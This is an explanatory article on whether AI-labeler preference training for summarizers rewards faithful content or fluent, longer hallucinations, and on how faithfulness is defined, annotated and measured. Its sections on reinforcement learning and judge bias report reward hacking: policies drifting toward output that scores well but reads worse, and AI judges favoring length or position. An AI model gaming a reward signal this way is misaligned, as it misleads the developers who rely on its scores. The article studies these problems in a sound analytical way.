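# Whether AI preference feedback rewards faithful summaries or fluent hallucinations

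## How does an AI's choice between two summaries become a training signal?

Automatic summarization produces a short text that carries the main content of a longer one, the source. Developers usually build a summarizer by training a language model on example summaries. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the resulting model is the SFT baseline. Many developers then add preference training, in which a judge picks the better of two summaries of the same source and the developers adjust the summarizer (the policy) to write more like the winners. When the judges are people and the training uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the judge is a language model, known as the AI labeler, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One reason to use an AI labeler is its lower cost.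 *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study that first appeared in 2023, estimates that one comparison costs about $0.06 with an AI labeler and $0.67 with a person.

A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it, and factual if every statement is true, whether or not the source contains it. A summary that adds a correct fact missing from the source can be factual but not faithful. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats such an addition as a hallucination. Hallucination here means any content that the source does not support, as it does in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020).

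One hypothesis is that AI labelers reward accuracy, because a capable model with the source in its prompt can detect unsupported statements and will choose the other summary. Training on its choices should then reduce hallucination. Another hypothesis is that labelers reward length and fluent prose even when the content is invented. Training could then raise the hallucination rate while the summaries win more comparisons. The same labeler may reward accuracy on some pairs and length and fluency on others.

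Recent evidence is mixed on whether AI judges prefer longer answers. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open language model, states that AI judges tend to prefer longer responses, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found three judges that favored answers expanded without new facts. But in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested five 2026 models as judges and found that they disfavored padded answers, which the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored. Their test items were mathematics and science questions, so this result applies to summaries only by analogy.

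### From token probabilities to a soft label

Lee and colleagues used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, taken from about 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had gathered for an earlier RLHF study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). For RLAIF, Lee and colleagues kept the pairs but replaced the human judgments with those of an AI labeler, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model.

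The labeler is a language model. Its prompt gives instructions, then the post and two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.65 for one summary and 0.35 for the other, whereas a hard label would record only 1 and 0.

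Soft labels preserve how strongly the labeler preferred one summary to the other. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced RLAIF to make a chatbot less harmful, reported much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. The advantage shrinks if the labeler writes out its reasoning before answering, because the reasoning usually commits it to one option and pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The *Constitutional AI* team therefore clamped these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. With Lee and colleagues' default summarization prompt, the labeler also reasons first, so some of their soft labels may be nearly hard.

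The labeler's choice also depends on the order of the two summaries. Lee and colleagues swapped the order and counted how often the labeler preferred the same position both times. The largest PaLM 2 did so on 18% of pairs and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, and the smallest nearly always chose the second. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues queried every pair in both orders and averaged the two results. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) model the log-odds in favor of a summary with a quality term and a position term that changes sign when the summaries trade places. These terms can't be separated if each pair is judged in only one order. The researchers also found systematic order effects in AI judgments on SummEval, a standard collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings.

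The precaution matters less with newer models. For the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. But all eight "typed decision models" in the same study showed a position bias. These cheap models return a probability for each option and write no text, so their output is much like the rescaled probabilities of "1" and "2".

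Averaging the scores from both orders doesn't always produce a useful label. If a labeler gives 0.95 to whichever summary comes first, the average is 0.5, which trains the reward model to score the two summaries equally, whatever they contain.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. A post describes a landlord who kept a tenant's deposit. Summary A is fluent and fairly complete, but it places the move in March, and the post gives no month. Summary B is short, a little clumsy and faithful. Suppose the labeler returns these probabilities:

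| Order in the prompt | P("1") | P("2") | Share for A after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| B first, A second | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average | | | 0.65 |

The labeler is biased toward the summary shown first, but it favors A in both orders. The soft label is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B.

### From the label to a reward

The next step condenses many thousands of such labels into a reward model, a network that takes a source and one summary and returns a single score, r. For a pair with a chosen and a rejected summary, training minimizes

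loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This value is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the chosen summary wins. The loss is small if the chosen summary already scores well above the rejected one and large if the scores are the wrong way round. Stiennon and colleagues used the same loss for human verdicts. For soft labels, Lee and colleagues used a cross-entropy version, which counts both possible outcomes in proportion to the label. With p as the label for A, it reads

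loss = −p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.8. The gap is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60. A hard label for A would give a loss of −log 0.60, or about 0.51. The soft label of 0.65 for A gives 0.65 × 0.51 + 0.35 × 0.91, or about 0.65. The hard-label loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets, while the soft-label loss reaches its minimum at a gap of about 0.62, where the sigmoid equals 0.65, and then rises.

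Either way, training moves the score of A, with its invented month, further above that of B. The label doesn't record why A won. The reward model learns what winners have in common from many pairs, and if winners tend to be long, it can easily learn to favor length. Human labels carry the same risk. Stiennon and colleagues tested one of their reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, on pairs in which a person had improved a summary by shortening it. The model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model did respond to content, though, scoring the original summary above a copy with the participants' roles reversed in 97.2% of cases.

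### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last stage, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of summaries that score well. Because the reward model scores a summary only once it is complete, the algorithm applies the same score to the tokens of the invented month and the tokens of the accurate sentences around it.

A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that chases its score can drift into odd writing that scores well anyway. This is a form of reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT baseline. Lee and colleagues maximized the average of

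(1 − β) × r − β × KL

with β set to 0.05. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those that the reward model has already learned to score. They also showed what a weak penalty does. Light optimization improved the summaries in the eyes of human labelers. Heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preference.

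With β at 0.05, the restraint is fairly loose. At the exact optimum of this objective, the odds of writing A instead of B grow by a factor of e^((1 − β) × gap / β) over the baseline. For a gap of 0.4, that is e^7.6, or about 2,000. Real training may not get that far. Lee and colleagues picked their final policy from several saved versions, partly by inspecting outputs and partly by asking a language model which version beat the SFT baseline more often, so AI preference entered the process a second time. Some reward hacking may have remained, since the trained policies often ended summaries with stray periods or spaces, which the researchers removed before human evaluation.

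The penalty measures how far the policy moves from the SFT baseline, not whether its summaries are faithful. If the baseline already invents details, the penalty does not discourage the policy from doing the same.

### Direct scoring and DPO

A reward model learns from summaries that an early policy wrote, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF, which drops the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the labeler receives the source and one summary and rates the summary from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler gives each. If the labeler puts 0.2 on a 6, 0.5 on a 7 and 0.3 on an 8, the score is 7.1. The score is then rescaled to the range from −1 to 1 to give the reward, which is about 0.36 here if the rescaling is linear. Because the labeler sees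 only one summary, the order of candidates cannot affect its rating. However, any preference it has for length or polish now reaches the policy directly. Lukassen and colleagues point to a related risk, that an irrelevant cue can shift the probability behind a verdict, and any reward computed from it, without ever reversing the verdict.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, keeps the pairs and drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula in terms of the reward. They solved that formula for the reward and put the result into the reward-model loss. What remains is

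loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected)])

The log-ratio of a summary is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a fixed reference model, normally the SFT baseline. The policy and the reference are identical at the start, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. The update is strongest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

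In this standard form, DPO uses hard labels. The 0.65 for summary A becomes "chosen", just as 0.99 would, so developers have to deal with doubtful pairs beforehand. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small experiment, kept a pair only if the AI judge picked the same text in both orders, which left 307 of 382 pairs. The landlord pair would have passed this filter. *Olmo 3* filtered by length instead. In a fifth of its AI-judged pairs, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one by roughly 540 tokens or more, and for chat data it discarded pairs that differed by more than 100 tokens.

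### What the prompt asks for

Everything after the token probabilities is arithmetic, so faithfulness can enter the signal only when the labeler compares the summaries. This makes the wording of the prompt important. Lee and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions for summaries. In the "Base" prompt, they tell the labeler that it is an expert rater and ask which summary is better. They do not define "better", so a labeler could follow the prompt exactly without checking any statement against the post.

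The "Detailed" prompt resembles the instructions that human annotators receive, and it names four criteria:

- coherence: the summary is easy to understand on its own and free of English errors
- accuracy: it "doesn't say things that aren't in the article", does not mix up people and does not mislead
- coverage: it includes the main information that a reader needs to understand the situation
- overall quality: it represents the post well, by these criteria and any others the labeler finds important

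The accuracy criterion is close to the definition of faithfulness above, but the labeler makes a single choice based on all four criteria, and the prompt assigns them no weights. In the landlord case, summary A is less accurate but has better coherence and coverage, so a labeler can prefer it and still follow the instructions. One variant of the prompt includes a worked example with scores out of ten. The losing summary gets 4 for accuracy and 8 for coverage, while the winner gets 9 and 6, so accuracy appears to outweigh coverage. But the loser also gets only 3 for coherence, against the winner's 7. The example therefore doesn't show how to judge a summary that reads well, covers the post and contains one invented detail.

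The d-RLAIF prompt is closer to "Base". It asks the model to rate the summary's quality given the text, from awful to perfect, and does not mention accuracy.

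## What makes a summary unfaithful, and do human annotators agree?

A summary can misreport information from its source or add information that the source doesn't contain. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* calls the first an intrinsic hallucination and the second an extrinsic one. One model in that study summarized a BBC article about the London mayoral race and described Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor", although the article presents him only as a likely candidate. This error is intrinsic because it garbles material from the source. Another model made an extrinsic error by giving the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which appears nowhere in the article. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source don't count as hallucinations.

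The researchers used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence reference summaries. Three trained annotators marked unsupported words in the summaries of 500 articles, and a summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word. Even by this strict rule, 76.9% of the reference summaries contained unsupported content, although journalists had written them. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 73.1% and intrinsic ones in 7.4%, and some summaries had both. The references probably contain so much unsupported content because each is the article's opening sentence, which often includes details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Four models trained on XSum had similar totals, from 73.1% to 79.3%, but 16.9% to 19.9% of their summaries contained intrinsic hallucinations, more than twice the rate in the references.

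Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such pairs teaches a model to add details that the source lacks, so the SFT baseline can already do this before preference training begins.

Intrinsic and extrinsic errors are not always easy to tell apart. Huang, Feng and colleagues' survey, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), defines an intrinsic error as one that the source contradicts. Its example is a news report of an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca, with no immediate reports of injuries. A summary places the quake in central Italy and says it killed at least seven people. The survey classes "central" as intrinsic, because the source has "north", and the deaths as extrinsic. Both choices are debatable. Lucca is in Tuscany, which Italy's statistics office counts as central Italy, and a reader could fairly say that the line about injuries contradicts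 seven deaths.

### Two errors in Reddit summaries

Both types of hallucination occur in the example summaries that Lee and colleagues publish from their trained policies. In one post, the writer fears a heart problem, but their parents won't let them use the family's medical insurance for a check-up. The RLHF summary adds "I'm 20 years old". As the researchers point out, the post neither states nor implies an age, so the hallucination is extrinsic.

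In the paper's showcase example, the writer of a post bought a friend's used PC for 5,000kr and a monitor from another seller for about 2,000kr, and an angry mother wants the PC to go back. According to the RLAIF summary, the writer bought "a used gaming-PC for 7000kr". Both amounts come from the post, but the summary attaches their total to the PC, which makes the error intrinsic. This classification is an interpretation of the printed texts, since the paper doesn't comment on the error. The rest of the summary suggests that "gaming-PC" doesn't include the monitor, though a lenient reader could take it that way. The summary says the mother wants it returned, and in the post she wants it returned to the friend, who didn't sell the monitor.

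The wrong price even appears in bold, as a salient detail. Lee and colleagues rate the RLAIF and RLHF summaries above the SFT baseline's, which they fault for missing key details. The baseline's summary gives no prices but has no apparent error. The RLHF summary gets both prices right, but in it the mother demands that the writer ask permission for purchases over 2,000kr. In the post, she only demands to know about them.

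### Seven kinds of error

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors more finely. Their examples refer to a short text in which the FDA, the US drug regulator, approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak. Scientists had sequenced the virus's DNA and then run trials.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
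|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb doesn't match the source | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | A participant or its attribute is wrong | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner is wrong | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They say", with no earlier mention of scientists |
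| Discourse link | The order or causal link is wrong | The trials came before the DNA sequencing |
| Out of article | The source doesn't contain the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Out-of-article errors are extrinsic hallucinations, and the first five types are mostly intrinsic. The price of 7,000kr could count as an entity error or a circumstance error, depending on whether it is an attribute of the PC or a circumstance of the purchase.

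Crowd workers applied this scheme to 2,250 summaries from models of 2020 or earlier. On CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset with summaries of about three sentences, 43% of the summaries contained an error, most often an entity or coreference error. On XSum, 92% did, and out-of-article and entity errors were the most common. Coreference and discourse-link errors, as defined here, need more than one sentence, so they never appear in XSum's one-sentence summaries.

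### Should true additions count as errors?

Some unsupported additions are true. For example, the article on the mayoral race never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's summary correctly gives it as 2016. *On Faithfulness and Factuality* argues for accepting such additions if they are true and improve the summary, as background knowledge can improve a sports report. Its results gave little reason to expect true additions from the models of the time. Annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to check the hallucinated summaries from the four models. Among the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations, all three annotators judged only about 6% to be factual, and about 10% for the best model. The researchers presumed that the journalists' summaries were factual and did not check them.

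Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) designed the labels in *FaithBench* to allow for disagreement. They collected 660 summaries by ten language models, mostly hard cases on which automatic detectors disagreed, and had 11 annotators mark the hallucinations. A hallucination is "benign" if the source clearly doesn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. It is "questionable" if people may differ on whether it is a hallucination at all. The mother who demands permission might be an example. The remaining hallucinations are "unwanted" and can be intrinsic or extrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination here must be untrue as well as unsupported, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

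These labels affect which model looks best. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had them, and it ranked fourth of ten models. When benign and questionable ones also counted, the figure rose to 84% and the model tied for seventh. GPT-4o had the fewest unwanted hallucinations, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had the fewest overall. The rates are high because the test set consists of difficult cases.

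Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that checking a summary only against its source is unfair to human writers. In their view, people usually add outside information on purpose to give context, while models more often make it up, and a source-only check penalizes both. They compared human reference summaries with the output of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets ranging from Chinese fiction to EU law. They scored the summaries with four automatic methods that split each one into small claims and look for evidence in external sources. Human summaries scored higher on average with all four methods, by 0.04 to 0.13.

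Their source-only results support the objection for one of the five datasets, SciNews, which pairs scientific papers with news reports for the general public. Human summaries in SciNews fell below the models' average when checked against the source alone, and recovered when external evidence was added. SciNews was also the only dataset whose prompt invited the models to explain technical terms. The other four prompts forbade outside information, and on those datasets the human summaries did not fall below the models' average even under the source-only check. The unfairness therefore seems to depend on the kind of summary.

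External checking relies on search engines, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may cover Chinese fiction and some EU legal texts poorly. A search could also find a published reference summary, or articles that repeat it, which would favor the human-written summary.

Pagnoni and colleagues take the stricter position that a summary should contain only what a reader can deduce from the article. This standard keeps the summary true to the source even when the source is wrong. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful, and checking it against outside sources would not reveal the problem.

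Private material often can't be checked against external evidence; no one can look up whether the Reddit user with the heart problem is 20 years old. An AI labeler that sees only a post and two summaries also lacks external evidence, and the "Detailed" prompt of Lee and colleagues accordingly defines accuracy by the post alone. So checking only against the source is the more practical standard for this kind of feedback, although a strict labeler would also reject the correct "2016".

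### How far annotators agree

Researchers test checkers and AI labelers against human labels, so disagreement among people limits what these tests can show. The usual measures of agreement, kappa and alpha, are 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The figures below come from different statistics and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

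| Study | What annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *On Faithfulness and Factuality* | Whether each word is faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | 0.67–0.73 |
| *On Faithfulness and Factuality* | Whether a hallucinated summary is factual | 0.88–0.91 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Whether a sentence contains an error | 0.58 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Which type of error it is | 0.39 |
| Bao and colleagues | Faithful or unwanted | 0.75 |
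| Bao and colleagues | Faithful or benign, questionable, or unwanted | 0.58 |

Agreement drops as the categories get finer. The 0.39 for error types covers only sentences that all three annotators had already judged to be wrong. On the simpler question of whether a sentence contains an error, 91% of annotators sided with the majority. This figure overstates agreement, because with three annotators and two options it can't fall below 67%.

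Several annotators together are more reliable than one. In a check on 20 summaries, the majority verdict of Pagnoni and colleagues' crowd workers agreed closely with an expert's (kappa 0.86). The team had also tried asking for a single rating of each whole summary, but agreement was lower than for single sentences.

Even experts can disagree about whether a summary is faithful. Most of the *FaithBench* annotators specialized in hallucination detection, yet when they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes as low as 0. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals can miss hallucinations, so some of the disagreement comes from oversight rather than differing standards.

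### One bad sentence in a good summary

By definition, one unsupported statement makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply this rule when they give a whole summary a single label, or whether they accept a summary that is mostly right. Five open-weight language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judged each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. The researchers then scored each summary by both the minimum and the mean of its sentence verdicts. The minimum follows the strict rule, so one unsupported sentence gives the summary a 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence gets 0.67. If annotators are strict and the models judge sentences accurately enough, the human labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

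On HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, the labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. For the largest judge on HaluEval, the correlations were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean did better for three of the five judges, and most of the gaps were small. A small gap doesn't rule out the bias, because in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

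The two clearest results are the least informative about how people judge summaries. HaluEval's makers treated existing reference summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful ones, so its labels are not human ratings. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of claims and answers to questions, and 54% of the "sentences" in a manual sample were fragments or otherwise impossible to judge. For some labels in the other benchmarks, annotators marked individual errors, and the benchmark's makers then applied the strict rule by counting any summary with a marked error as unfaithful.

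The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. On AggreFact-CNN, the test is valid only if the judges are wrong on fewer than 17.5% of sentences. Their estimated error rates are 12% to 16%, but these estimates are based on 82 sentences, and the upper bounds of the 95% confidence intervals are 22% to 26%.

A manual review gave more direct evidence that labels for whole summaries hide real errors. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labeled faithful in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labeled faithful on AggreFact-CNN, 7% on DiverSumm, 14% on HaluEval and 40% on AggreFact-Other. The researchers reread a sample and confirmed that 10 of 13 flagged sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 5 of 10 on DiverSumm were unfaithful. The number of confirmed cases in these two benchmarks is small, but the true number may be higher, since an error came up for review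 only if all five judges had caught it.

Sentence-level labels can also miss errors. The researchers split sentences from two other datasets into smaller claims, and the human sentence labels correlated better with the mean in all ten comparisons. They reviewed 20 suspicious sentences and confirmed errors in nine. In one, the summary states that a city "will provide" land for housing, but the source reports only a recommendation to approve the terms.

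Zhang and colleagues warn that an automatic checker can match human labels best by being as lenient as the annotators. Averaging sentence scores could also favor long summaries. Suppose a two-sentence summary and a four-sentence summary each contain one unfaithful sentence. The strict rule rejects both, but the mean gives the short one 0.5 and the long one 0.75. A judge who works from an overall impression might therefore prefer the longer summary, even without valuing length itself.

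### Errors per sentence and errors per summary

The strict rule works against long summaries, because each added sentence is another chance to make an error. If every sentence has a 5% chance of containing one, independently of the others, the chance that a summary of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 9.8% for two sentences and 14.3% for three. A policy that moves from two sentences to three would raise its hallucination rate per summary by almost half, even though each sentence is as reliable as before. If training also lowered the chance of an error per sentence to 3.5%, 10.1% of the three-sentence summaries would still contain one, slightly more than the original 9.8%. The increase is smaller if errors tend to cluster in the same summaries.

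This matters for preference training because Lee and colleagues' policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT baseline. The error rate per summary could rise simply because the summaries are longer, and the rate per sentence could fall even if more summaries contain an error.

Which of two models hallucinates more can depend on whether we count summaries or words. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality*, 63.3% of summaries from a model that can copy words from the source had extrinsic hallucinations, compared with 64.1% from a model built on the pretrained network BERT. But the copying model's hallucinated passages were longer, and annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 for the BERT model.

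## How do entailment and question-answering metrics check a summary?

People can't check every summary a policy writes, so researchers often measure hallucination with automatic metrics. The oldest ones count shared words. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures how many words and short word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary a person wrote. This overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Huang and colleagues compare "I am having vacation in Hawaii" with "I am not having vacation in Hawaii". The second sentence contains all six words of the first and four of its five two-word sequences.

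ROUGE also doesn't compare the summary with the source. On XSum, where most reference summaries contain details the source doesn't support, a model scores higher when it hallucinates the same detail as the reference.

### Entailment metrics

Entailment metrics use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An NLI classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns three probabilities that add up to one: that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To check a summary, researchers use the source as the premise, the summary as the hypothesis, and the probability of entailment as the score. Contradiction corresponds roughly to an intrinsic hallucination and neutral to an extrinsic one, and both lower the score.

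Early attempts to check summaries with entailment classifiers failed. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite a test in which an off-the-shelf classifier reached 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to length, because the classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences and a news article has dozens. In their example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in the four-sentence source, but the classifier gave a 0.91 probability of entailment when it received both texts whole.

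SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the classifier on every pair:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, keeps the highest value in each column, which is the best support any source sentence offers. It then averages these values to get 0.67. The table shows which sentence lacks support, but the average partly hides this by still giving the summary some credit. Taking the lowest value would enforce the strict rule, but then a single misjudged sentence could make a faithful summary fail.

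The other version, SummaC-Conv, sorts every value in a column into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for the sentence. Laban and colleagues compared the methods by balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. Over six datasets, SummaC-Conv reached 74.4%, SummaC-ZS 72.1% and a classifier that read whole texts 61.3%.

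Splitting the text matters less when the classifier has better training data. With a classifier trained on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, comparing sentence pairs instead of whole texts raised the zero-shot score from 56.4% to 70.3%. When the training data also included VitaminC, a dataset built largely from Wikipedia revisions, both methods scored 72.1%.

Comparing sentence pairs can also miss faithful statements that need support from several source sentences. A summary of the gaming-PC post could correctly say that the PC and monitor together cost about 7,000kr (5,000kr plus about 2,000kr), but if the post gives the prices in separate sentences, neither sentence entails the total. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Using blocks of two source sentences raised the score only slightly, from 74.4% to 74.7%.

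*MiniCheck* (2024) gives a harder example from an interview about airlines. One speaker expects airlines to blame the weather and labor problems, and another accepts the weather as an excuse but not labor. A summary says experts reject both excuses. To find the error, a checker has to connect the two speakers' remarks and then judge the claims about weather and labor separately.

Huang and colleagues note that NLI classifiers also tend to rely on shared words, so a summary that copies the article's wording can score high even when it garbles the facts. A faithful summary in different words can score too low. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, found that the metrics they tested needed a lower cut-off on XSum, where summaries are freely worded, than on CNN/DailyMail, where they stay close to the article. With one cut-off for both, a metric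 may reject faithful paraphrases or accept errors in near-copies.

A classifier's background knowledge is another possible source of error. Classifiers start from language models that have learned many facts about the world, so a classifier might accept "2016" as the year of the London mayoral election even though the article never gives the date. The metric would then measure something closer to factuality than to faithfulness.

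The makers of FactCC, a checker from 2020, tried to avoid the mismatch between NLI data and summaries by training it on automatically altered sentences from news articles. Paraphrases served as supported examples, and sentences with an added negation or a swapped name served as unsupported ones. FactCC scored 75.9% on its makers' own test summaries but only 57.6% on summaries from *On Faithfulness and Factuality* and 59.4% on those that Pagnoni and colleagues had labeled. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) attribute the drop to simple artificial errors not resembling the errors that models make on datasets like XSum.

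### Question-answering metrics

QA metrics look for differences between the answers that the summary and the source give to the same questions. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 metrics, describes four steps:

1. A program picks out possible answers in the summary, such as names and key phrases, and a model writes a question for each.
2. A question-answering model answers each question from the source, or returns "no answer".
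3. The metric compares the two answers to each question.
4. It combines the results into one score, usually an average.

If the program picks 7,000kr as an answer from the RLAIF summary of the gaming-PC post, the question might be "How much did the PC cost?" The answer in the source is 5,000kr, and the mismatch reveals the intrinsic error. For an extrinsic error, the program should return "no answer" when it checks the source. For example, if the question about the heart-problem post is "How old is the writer?", the answer in the summary is 20, but the source has no answer.

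The question-answering metrics differ in where their questions come from and how they compare answers. FEQA and QAGS, both from 2020, generate questions only from the summary. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them, so its score mixes faithfulness with coverage. QAFactEval is a later attempt to improve the method. Q², designed for dialogue, uses an NLI classifier to compare the answers. If the answers are "7,000 kr" and "5,000 kr", for example, a word-overlap comparison gives partial credit for the shared "kr", while a classifier should find a contradiction.

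A poorly chosen question can hide an error. "What did the writer buy for 7,000kr?" contains the wrong price, but a question-answering model might still answer "a PC" from the source, which would count as a match. Q² discards questions that the model can't answer correctly from the summary, but it would keep this one.

Averaging can also hide errors here. In an example from *TRUE*, the source text says French police questioned a politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The summary says she was claimed to have worked illegally. Most questions about this summary get the same answer from both texts, so Q² gave it a high score.

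Inference is difficult for QA metrics too, because the question-answering model normally copies its answer from the source. It can find 5,000kr or 2,000kr, but it can't add them, so a correct total would be marked as an error. QA metrics are also slow. On the same hardware, Laban and colleagues processed 23 to 34 documents a minute with QuestEval and FEQA, compared with more than 430 with SummaC.

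### Why plain accuracy misleads

If most summaries are faithful, a checker can get high accuracy by accepting everything. Balanced accuracy prevents this by giving the two groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (faithful items accepted / all faithful items + unfaithful items flagged / all unfaithful items)

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, give the full counts for their checker on RAGTruth, a collection of claims that language models produced from supplied documents:

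| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15,045 supported claims | 13,649 | 1,396 |
| 1,266 hallucinated claims | 282 | 984 |

HalluGuard classified 89.7% of the claims correctly, but a checker that accepted every claim would get 92.2% right while catching no hallucinations. HalluGuard's balanced accuracy is about 84%, compared with 50% for that checker. Still, only 984 of the 2,380 claims HalluGuard flagged (41%) were hallucinated, so using its flags to remove bad training examples would mostly remove good ones.

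Balanced accuracy also determines how well a checker can measure a change in a policy's hallucination rate. Let h be the true rate, a the share of faithful summaries that the checker accepts, and b the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. The measured rate is then

(1 − a) × (1 − h) + b × h = (1 − a) + (a + b − 1) × h

The factor in front of h equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 84%, the factor is 0.68, so a true fall in h from 15% to 10% appears as a fall of 3.4 points. At 65%, the same fall appears as only 1.5 points, which a small test could easily miss.

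### Tests against human labels

Human judges can also confuse faithfulness with good writing. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had three experts and five crowd workers rate summaries of the same 100 news articles from 16 summarizers. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (faithfulness), fluency and relevance. The two groups' ratings hardly correlated. Crowd workers tended to give similar scores on all four scales, perhaps because their overall impression influenced each rating. One summary was faithful but repeated words, as in "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

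Fabbri and colleagues then ranked the summarizers by expert rating and by each metric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On consistency, the best metric was a version of ROUGE that counts three-word sequences, at 0.71. The researchers suspect that this result, which seems to contradict the case against word overlap, reflects how much the summarizers copied. Copied text is usually faithful and shares long sequences with other summaries. A simple measure of the length of copied passages reached 0.65, and even summary length reached 0.43. Because the rankings compare whole systems, they don't show that ROUGE can detect errors in individual summaries.

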